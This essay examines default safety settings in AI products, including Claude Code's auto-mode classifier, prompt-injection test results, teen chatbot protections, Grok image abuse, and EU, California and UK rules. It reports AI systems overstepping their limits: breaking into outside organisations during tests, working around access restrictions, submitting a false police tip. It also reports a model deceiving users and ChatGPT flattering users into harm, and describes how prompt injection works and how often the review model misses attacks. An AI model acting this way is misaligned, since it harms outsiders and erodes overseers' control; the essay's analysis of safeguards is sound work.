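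The 90 percent and the one in 10,000 are guesses, and the figures for the second model come from different tests of different versions. The example also leaves out the need for somebody to be there to answer, which may be the biggest drawback of asking permission. A programmer who gets a question every few minutes can't do much else. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although they may already have been more productive.

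Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before a task, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. Some of the plan rejections must be a matter of taste, so the 39 percent doesn't measure dangers avoided, but it suggests that people pay attention to questions that are rare and concern something they understand. An agent's maker could have it ask for approval of the plan, then ask again only when an action goes beyond it.

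### How good the second model is

The 89 percent comes from commands that were obviously dangerous. Auto mode did worse on real mistakes, which tend to look like ordinary work. In tests, it let through 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

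Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the second model, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the test.

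Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it is if the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones.

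Auto mode is the more secure default only for users who don't read permission prompts. Most of the evidence suggests that they far outnumber the users who do, so Anthropic's change probably made its typical customer safer, even though it removed a human check. Careful users can switch back to prompts with a keyboard shortcut.

The change also affects who is to blame. A maker could blame the user for approving a harmful command, just as a camera maker could blame an owner who never changed the password. That defence is harder to make when the maker's own model approved the command.

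### Prompt injection

Outsiders can make an AI agent act harmfully through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the text as an instruction. The text might be in a web page, an email or a file, and the user may never see it. Researchers have described the problem publicly since 2022, so companies selling agents today almost certainly know about it.

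In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against the then-current versions of Claude Code and Codex. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or enabling fraud. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results.

| Agent | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
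| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with the latest Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Claude's models withstood nearly every attack even without permission checks, so most of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves. Reviewing actions made a much bigger difference for Codex, cutting successful attacks by more than two thirds.

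The comparison is not neutral, since Anthropic paid for it. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, and the test left out the protections built into each company's own browser tools. The attacks do not seem to have favoured Claude, since their designers had refined them against an older Claude model. But nobody had tailored them to the models in the test, as a determined attacker would try to do.

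Claude Code may still be vulnerable despite its score of zero. Repeating a scenario ten times reveals less than trying ten different ones. If one in 50 kinds of scenario were open to attack, a sample of 72 would miss them all nearly a quarter of the time. Even a very low success rate matters when attacks are easy to repeat, as Mirai's login attempts were. At a rate of 0.09 percent, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

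The comparison with passwords fails for prompt injection, because no complete and practical fix exists. To be of much use, an agent has to read material that other people wrote, and an attacker's instructions reach it as text, just as the user's do. Makers can scan what the agent reads, check what it does, limit what it can access and train the model to ignore planted instructions. Each measure makes attacks less likely to succeed, but none reliably stops them all.

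A ban on products vulnerable to prompt injection would therefore ban agents. But a maker can still be at fault for leaving out protection it already has. The second model uses little extra computing for each action, and in August Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code users for it. If an agent's maker had a review step this cheap and effective but shipped it turned off, that would be a known defect in the full sense, even though the step stops only some attacks.

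### Agents and servers without a password

Some AI software can also have the older defect. People run programs such as OpenClaw, an agent, and Ollama, which runs AI models, on their own machines. These programs can take instructions over a network. If one is open to the internet and requires no login, a stranger can use it as easily as its owner can. A stranger mainly gets free computing power from a model server, but an agent may give them access to whatever it can reach, including the owner's files and messages.

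Unlike prompt injection, this defect can be fixed completely and easily by having the program accept connections only from the computer it runs on until the owner sets a password. An owner may still open it to the internet by mistake, as Amazon's customers did with storage that was private by default. A count of exposed machines therefore does not show that the maker chose a bad default unless we also know that the program was open when first installed. Owners may have opened it later, perhaps by following a guide that skipped the password.

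In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no real internet access, so they treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic said they got in through basic methods, such as weak passwords and connections that required no login, rather than complex flaws (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

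A Google test in May went wrong in a similar way. Google's model Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time.

In these cases, a cheap fix at one organisation would have limited the effect of a mistake at another. An AI agent can work out new password guesses for each target, whereas Mirai used a fixed list of logins. This weakens the old argument that a password is good enough if it isn't on any list.

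### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes harm to people who had never bought or used an agent. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others it submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, including some that belonged to American government agencies.

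The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. It submitted a message claiming to have seen somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

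The website's records marked the message as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Anthropic found out about it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (the accounts differ by a day). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had known nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they said companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

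Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic explaining that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions works like an open default because it allows whatever its writer forgot. The secure alternative would have let the model read any page but submit nothing unless the instructions specifically allowed it. That would have hindered a test of this kind very little, but an agent that can't submit forms can't book a table or file an expense claim.

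Permission prompts would not have helped, because this was an automated test with nobody to answer them. The same is true of any agent that works overnight or in large numbers, which is increasingly how companies want to use them. For those agents, the only safeguards are the model's own training, a second model and limits on what the agent can reach.

Anthropic chose the last of these, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked every case in the report, though tools usually do well on the cases that prompted their design. The company attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

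The practical harm was small, and Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. But in Philadelphia, a spam filter, not one of Anthropic's safeguards, kept a false lead from reaching detectives. The police and the other agencies also had to spend time checking their systems for a problem they hadn't caused.

AI companies bear more of the consequences of such mistakes than camera makers did, because anyone can trace Claude to Anthropic. Newspapers on several continents covered the false tip.

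### What buyers can see and what users change

Most of the harm a coding agent does falls on its user or the user's employer, so an informed buyer has good reason to pay for safety. A coding agent's safety settings are also easier for a buyer to see than a camera's. Claude Code shows its current permission mode, and users quickly notice whether it asks before acting.

Buyers cannot see how good the protection behind the setting is. Auto mode and Auto-review look similar, and a programmer could use either for a year without learning how many planted instructions would get past it. One of the two sellers paid for the clearest published comparison. Many companies publish only the tests in which they do well, so a lack of bad published results is little evidence that a product is safe.

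Business customers have more influence. Their administrators can enforce one setting for the whole company or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted it because the constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off checks altogether.

In June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. Almost half of users had written their own rules allowing certain commands. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent have rules that are nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, so between about a quarter and a half of users had effectively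 turned off command review.

A camera's default settings never bother its owners, so they seldom change them, but a default that interrupts people many times a day gives them a reason to turn it off. They may then be less safe than if the maker had chosen a default that interrupted them less often, because the switch turns off the useful questions along with the pointless ones.

Auto mode partly addresses this by setting aside rules that would let nearly any command through without a check. But Anthropic did not change defaults that users had set themselves. It only sent some of them one message asking whether they wanted to switch. Amazon similarly locked new storage buckets but left existing ones unchanged. As a result, users who had turned off every check, who have the most to gain from the new default, are among the least likely to get it.

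### The model that OpenAI did not release

Anthropic made auto mode the default, stopped charging for it and turned off internet access in its tests, although no law specifically required it to. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice, confirming on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back for directions.

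Any setting that relies on an agent asking permission fails if the agent doesn't ask. A second model can block some of the agent's actions, but every other check becomes harder if the agent also deceives people. OpenAI could not fix this flaw by changing a default, so it withheld the product.

Before this decision, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced in August stronger monitoring and security for the company's research. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

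This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that only regulation makes companies act. OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its rivals kept selling, which the camera makers in the earlier example could not afford to do. The case also met the main condition of the other voluntary fixes, since one company controlled the whole product and needed nobody else's agreement.

But OpenAI faced other pressures. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems. OpenAI also announced the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported the story that day. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's break-ins until the same newspaper contacted it. Public attention puts some of the pressure on companies that a law might, but only over incidents that reporters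 find out about.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one making it. After the same tests, a company with less money or a closer rival could have released the model, and the public might never have learned the results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, similarly called Anthropic's October report encouraging but also a sign that independent outsiders need to check AI systems.

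The objection is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders. A programmer who dislikes Claude Code's default can change it or buy another agent, but the Philadelphia police had no say in what the model could submit to their website and could not tell that a machine had written the tip.

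## Chatbots and image generators whose safeguards cost engagement

A camera maker earns money at the sale, so a secure default causes it little more than some set-up trouble. A chatbot company earns money from subscriptions and advertising as long as people keep coming back. If a safeguard ends a conversation or turns away a group of users, the company loses income every month. In late 2025, the average daily user of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, spent 70 to 80 minutes a day on it.

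The seller's test from earlier, *P + L > C*, needs another term for such products. Let *E* be the income the company loses because people use the safer version less. A safeguard then pays only if

*P + L > C + E*

Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users who each bring in 50 cents a month, and a daily time limit would halve their use. If income falls in proportion, the limit costs the company $3 million a year, even if it is cheap to program. The company has a financial reason to add the limit only if it expects to avoid larger losses from settlements, legal fees and departing customers, and before anyone has sued, it may expect to avoid none.

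### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT agree with people and praise them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT to encourage them to go hungry, and it did.

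Part of the cause was user feedback. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and safe, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

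OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but did not test this update to GPT-4o for it before launch. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Staff had also discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and a week later admitted that this had been a mistake.

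A trial like this favours flattery because it records which version people prefer. If the company measures how much people like a reply but not the harm the reply does, it will trade safety for engagement without anyone deciding to.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. No law required these changes, and neither lawsuits nor app stores seem to have played a part. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI emphasizes user feedback and internal monitoring, which is much the same explanation because the feedback included complaints.

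The fix was also unusually easy. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so one change reached everybody, and the earlier version was ready to restore. *E* was small because people had used the flattering version for only a few days, so few could have grown attached to it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to hold a model back because of its behaviour even when users in trials like it. Outsiders would find this hard to check. Some adults may also fairly object that they want a warm and agreeable assistant. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that one default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Letting people choose ChatGPT's personality would respect their tastes, but people harmed by flattery may well choose more of it.

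### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate exchanges with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that Character.AI introduced changes the same day meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. The company therefore knew of the danger by October 2024 at the latest.

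Character.AI let teenagers keep chatting for another year. On October 29, 2025, it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and said it would end such chats for them by November 25. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms the date. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the app to lose about 10 percent of its 20 million users as a result.

In its statement, Character.AI gave the unusual reason that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long, absorbing conversations are themselves the risk, filtering out sexual or violent replies does not remove it, and the complete fix is to withdraw the main product from the people at risk. Camera makers did not have to do this to get rid of shared passwords.

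The statement credited news reports, regulators, safety experts and parents. Futurism noted that the statement mentioned none of the lawsuits, and the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, declined to discuss them. But the company had introduced its earlier safeguards on the day Garcia sued, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes a growing number of suits over the following year. The lawsuits probably mattered most, because they put a price on *L*. A bill on companion chatbots and minors, which two US senators had announced the day before, may have influenced the timing. Character.AI settled several of the suits in early 2026.

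Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect, but the ban may not have been the cause. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* had warned that the change could hurt the company's finances. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the business was losing money unsustainably even without its legal costs.

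Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its income from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors were a tenth of users and accounted for a tenth of both sums, the ban cost at most $530,000 a month in income and saved about $1 million in computing. Teenagers may have used the app more than adults and paid less, in which case the ban saved more and cost less than this. In August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

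So *E* may have been negative in the short run. A company in that position might still want to keep its teenage users because it hopes to earn from them later, or because heavy use impresses investors. Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

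There seems to be no public test of how many minors still get past Character.AI's ban. The ban may also have done some harm. Character.AI gave minors 27 days before it took effect, and a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that teenagers who lost an AI companion too quickly might be at greater risk of self-harm or suicide.

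### Parental controls and teen mode in ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had played a role. OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2 and launched them on September 29. Between those dates it published *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. Gulfshore Business' *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls* connects the changes to both the Raine case and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. No court had ruled against OpenAI, so the threat of liability seems to have been enough to produce the controls.

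The parental controls did not themselves change the default, because a parent and a teenager first had to link their accounts. Thurrott explains that linking automatically gave the teenager's account stronger protections. The teenager could unlink at any time, though the parent would be notified. Parents could not read the conversations, but OpenAI would alert them if its system detected acute distress. The evidence on defaults suggests that most families would not link their accounts, and so would get none of these protections.

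OpenAI went further on August 18, 2026, with ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18, automatically gets a version with stronger protections. Unlike the parental controls, this is a secure default. OpenAI was facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people at the time, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

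Two advocacy groups soon tested it. The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some protections held, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some got worse. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm ran the second test from October 13 to 16. Brinsa gives the fullest account in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. On every account, they asked the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

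| Stage of the test | Answers judged harmful | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 49 | 41% |
| After up to 20 more minutes on each safe answer | 98 | 82% |

Forty-nine of the 71 answers that began as safe (69 percent) turned harmful when the researchers persisted, often by describing the question as homework, research or fiction. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the researchers counted its unfinished conversations as safe, so the final figure may be slightly low.

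Neither test shows how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous answer, because the questions were deliberately difficult and each group judged the answers itself. The centre's test also had no adult account for comparison, so it cannot show whether teen mode helps a little or not at all. Common Sense Media's before-and-after design is better for measuring that. OpenAI replied to the centre that it was reviewing the findings and that researchers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

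### Whether the parents hear

The test results for parental alerts are more troubling. ChatGPT sent parents only two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Common Sense Media's testers received none on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after explicit conversations about suicidal thoughts. Alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. In the centre's test, the British and Irish parents received a warning less than 15 minutes after the researchers first raised suicide or self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents received nothing for at least five days. No parent received an alert about eating disorders.

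Two alerts in 450 prompts may not be as bad as it sounds. OpenAI's system checks for signs that a teenager may hurt themselves, and trained reviewers then decide whether to contact the parent. Reporting every difficult question would drive teenagers to unlink their accounts or ask elsewhere, and it would make real warnings easier to miss, as constant permission prompts do for programmers. But the same questions produced an alert in two countries and none in two others, which is hard to explain as careful judgement.

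OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because only OpenAI knows which conversations reached a reviewer. Parents, like camera buyers, can see that the alert feature exists but not how well it works. If they receive no alert, the child could be fine or the alert could have failed. A parent who trusts the alerts may watch less closely than one who has none.

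### Age checks, privacy and refusals

Any default that depends on age will put some people in the wrong group. Character.AI's system guesses a user's age partly from the types of characters they choose to chat with, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Suppose a system like this catches 90 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults, on an app with 20 million users of whom a tenth are minors:

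| | Flagged as a minor | Treated as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million minors | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| 18 million adults | 900,000 | 17.1 million |

One in three flagged users would be an adult. A stricter system that caught 98 percent of minors but flagged 20 percent of adults would catch 160,000 more minors and wrongly flag another 2.7 million adults, or about 17 for each extra minor.

An adult placed in the wrong group must either accept a restricted product or prove their age, usually with an identity document or a photo of their face. Many would rather not give either to a chatbot company, and Character.AI's bankruptcy has given them a good reason. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13, 2026, bid $10 million for the app and its users' chats, on condition that the chats could be transferred without asking users again. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt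 Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the app has more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors.

The same bidder won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated December 2, the company said that no accounts or data of under-18s would go to the buyer. It disputed that the deal was a sale to a data buyer, saying the buyer plans to keep the app running. The court is due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8. The exclusion can protect only the minors whom Character.AI has identified, so the chats of a teenager who passed as an adult may be transferred to the buyer along with those of adults.

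Stricter refusals would also affect legitimate users. The centre's researchers got many of their harmful answers by saying they were writing fiction or doing homework, but novelists and students say the same things truthfully. A chatbot that refused every such request would block a good deal of lawful writing and research, and would turn away some people who were trying to help a friend. The argument for accepting this is much stronger in a version for 13-year-olds than in one for adults, so the problem again depends on how well the company can tell the two groups apart.

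### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok is the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Around the turn of 2026, X users found they could reply to somebody else's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. As with the Mirai attacks, the people harmed had no part in the transaction. The users who asked for the pictures got what they wanted, so they gave the company no reason to stop.

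Software for undressing people in photographs had been notorious for years, so the defect was known. A company that runs its own image generator can make it refuse requests to undress people. Some attempts will get through, but the typical request on X was a short sentence in plain language, which is easier to catch.

X first responded in early January by limiting image generation on the network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures and linked the rest to a payment method, but it also gave people a reason to subscribe. A few days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, including subscribers.

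By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, and several US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The order of events suggests that governments influenced X more than they influenced the changes at OpenAI and Character.AI, because losing a country or an app store would hurt X far more than losing the users who wanted the pictures. But press coverage was also intense, and everything happened within about two weeks, so it is impossible to say which pressure was decisive. Existing laws against sharing intimate fakes, including Britain's, had not stopped X from releasing the feature.

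A block on editing images of real people also restricts some lawful expression. It can stop a satirist from mocking a politician, a swimwear shop from dressing a model who has agreed to it, or adults from altering pictures of themselves, because the software cannot tell who has consented. These restrictions are minor compared with the harm the block prevents, and most of these people could use other tools.

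The change did not help people whose altered pictures were already circulating. Virginia and Oregon have sued over Grok's creation of sexualised images of children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Oregon also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety.

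## Rules on the default settings of AI products

No law yet governs the default settings of AI products the way the UK's password ban governs those of cameras, but several binding rules apply to some of them. EU law covers security and compensation, and California now requires companion chatbots to have certain settings for children. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to measure their effects.

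| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of a default |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security duties start in December 2027 | A secure configuration, for software on the user's own device |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by December 9, 2026 | Nothing specific, but sellers must pay for some harm |
| EU AI Act | Notices since August 2026, high-risk duties from December 2027 | For most chatbots and agents, only a notice that the user is dealing with AI |
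| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Break reminders for users the company knows are minors |
| California's Adam's Law | Most duties start in July 2027 | Memory and notifications off for children, and time limits |
| UK code for AI security | Voluntary since January 2025 | Nothing binding |

### Secure defaults for AI software in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to ship in a secure default configuration, and whether this covers a piece of AI software depends on where the software runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's final guidance treats an app that a user downloads and installs as a product, but not software that runs remotely and that the user only visits. Claude Code should therefore count as a product, since programmers install it on their own computers, but a chatbot used in a web browser should not.

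The act may cover the same chatbot when someone opens it through a phone app. It treats remote processing as part of a product if the maker designed the processing and the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and a chat app cannot answer without the model on the company's servers. If regulators read the act this way, a company would have to give secure default settings to its app users but not to its website users, although both face the same risks.

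The act also covers only security. An agent that obeys strangers because it requires no login would clearly not comply. It is less clear whether the duty covers an agent that deletes files by mistake, with no attacker involved. The act does not cover a chatbot that flatters people or engages a child in sexual roleplay.

Prompt injection is the hardest case. No agent is fully immune to it, so a literal reading of the act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would keep agents off the EU market. Regulators will more likely look at whether the maker used the protections it had. Under that test, shipping an agent with an effective review step turned off could be a breach.

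The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds little for now. Its strictest duties, including risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, which do not normally include coding agents or companion chatbots. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for eight categories of use, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

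### Compensation for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the seller was careless. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares software makers under the directive to a company that makes kettles. A seller can be liable for faulty updates, and for missing security updates, for as long as it controls the software. The directive covers software however the customer gets it, including the browser chatbots that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

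A directive generally has to become national law before anyone can use it to sue a company. Austria's consultation on its draft law ended on November 12, and by December 4 the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Austrians harmed by software will therefore probably have to rely on the old rules for a while.

In the seller's test, the directive raises *L*, the seller's expected liability. How far it does so depends on the kind of harm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for money they lose. The bank JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive also covers damaged property and lost data, but not data that people use for work. Applied to cases like those in earlier sections, it would have these results:

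- A family could claim for a death or a medically recognised psychological injury that a defective chatbot caused.
- A private user could claim for family photographs that an agent deleted.
- A company could not claim for a customer database that an agent deleted.
- Websites that lost trade in an attack like the one on Dyn could not claim from the camera makers.
- A police force could not claim for time spent on a false tip, and the Philadelphia tip came from an internal test, not from a product on sale.

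Liability therefore adds least where agents work for businesses and where outsiders lose time or money. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier, then withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including harm during testing. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued that people don't consider a dangerously defective product, such as an exploding phone charger, innovative.

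The Product Liability Directive also makes specific rules on defaults more useful. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes the product was defective. A claimant could then point to the broken rule instead of arguing about what a careful AI company would have done.

### California's defaults for children

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), every company must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them by default at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual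 content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The reminder is a weak safeguard. The average daily user of Character.AI, who spent 70 to 80 minutes a day on it, would never have seen one. The duty also applies only if the company knows that the user is a minor, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer obligations.

In September 2026 California replaced these duties with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It passed by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Companies must either determine each user's age or treat everybody as a child. The text, as published by CalMatters (2026), sets four defaults that only a parent can change:

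- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones. There are some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of the company's chatbots together.

Under Adam's Law, the defaults stay as they are if no parent has linked an account, which corrects the main weakness in OpenAI's first parental controls. The law also gives users of unknown age the child's version. This default is secure, unlike that of the older SB 243, which gives those users the adult product.

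The two-hour limit also burdens adults. A company that doesn't check ages cannot lift it for anyone until it actually knows that the person is an adult, so it has a strong reason to check. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that phone apps will mostly rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. The operating system collects the age when someone sets up an account, and this may be only the age somebody typed in. Websites will need stronger evidence, such as identity documents or an estimate from the user's face, because the state's proposed regulations reject a user's own statement of age.

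A company that bars minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Many small companies will probably bar minors, and teenagers will lose access to their chatbots, as they did at Character.AI.

California also demands far more proof from chatbot companies than from device makers. A company that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, and must undergo an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue. SB-327, the state's device law, requires no such assessments or audits and gives users no right to sue.

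Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the new defaults don't start until July 1. Unless a separate clause delays the repeal of SB 243's duties to minors, neither those duties nor the new defaults will apply during the six months in between.

### The UK's voluntary code

The UK government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and a full European standard about a year after the code. The rules for connected devices began the same way.

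| Step | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | Early 2026 |
| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Binding rules in force | April 2024 | None |

Binding rules for devices came five and a half years after the code. At that pace, binding rules for AI would come in the summer of 2030. But the device code opened with "no default passwords", which ministers could turn into law almost unchanged. Both codes have 13 headings, but those in the AI code mostly describe good practice, such as training staff, assessing threats and monitoring how a system behaves, so Parliament would first have to decide which settings to require.

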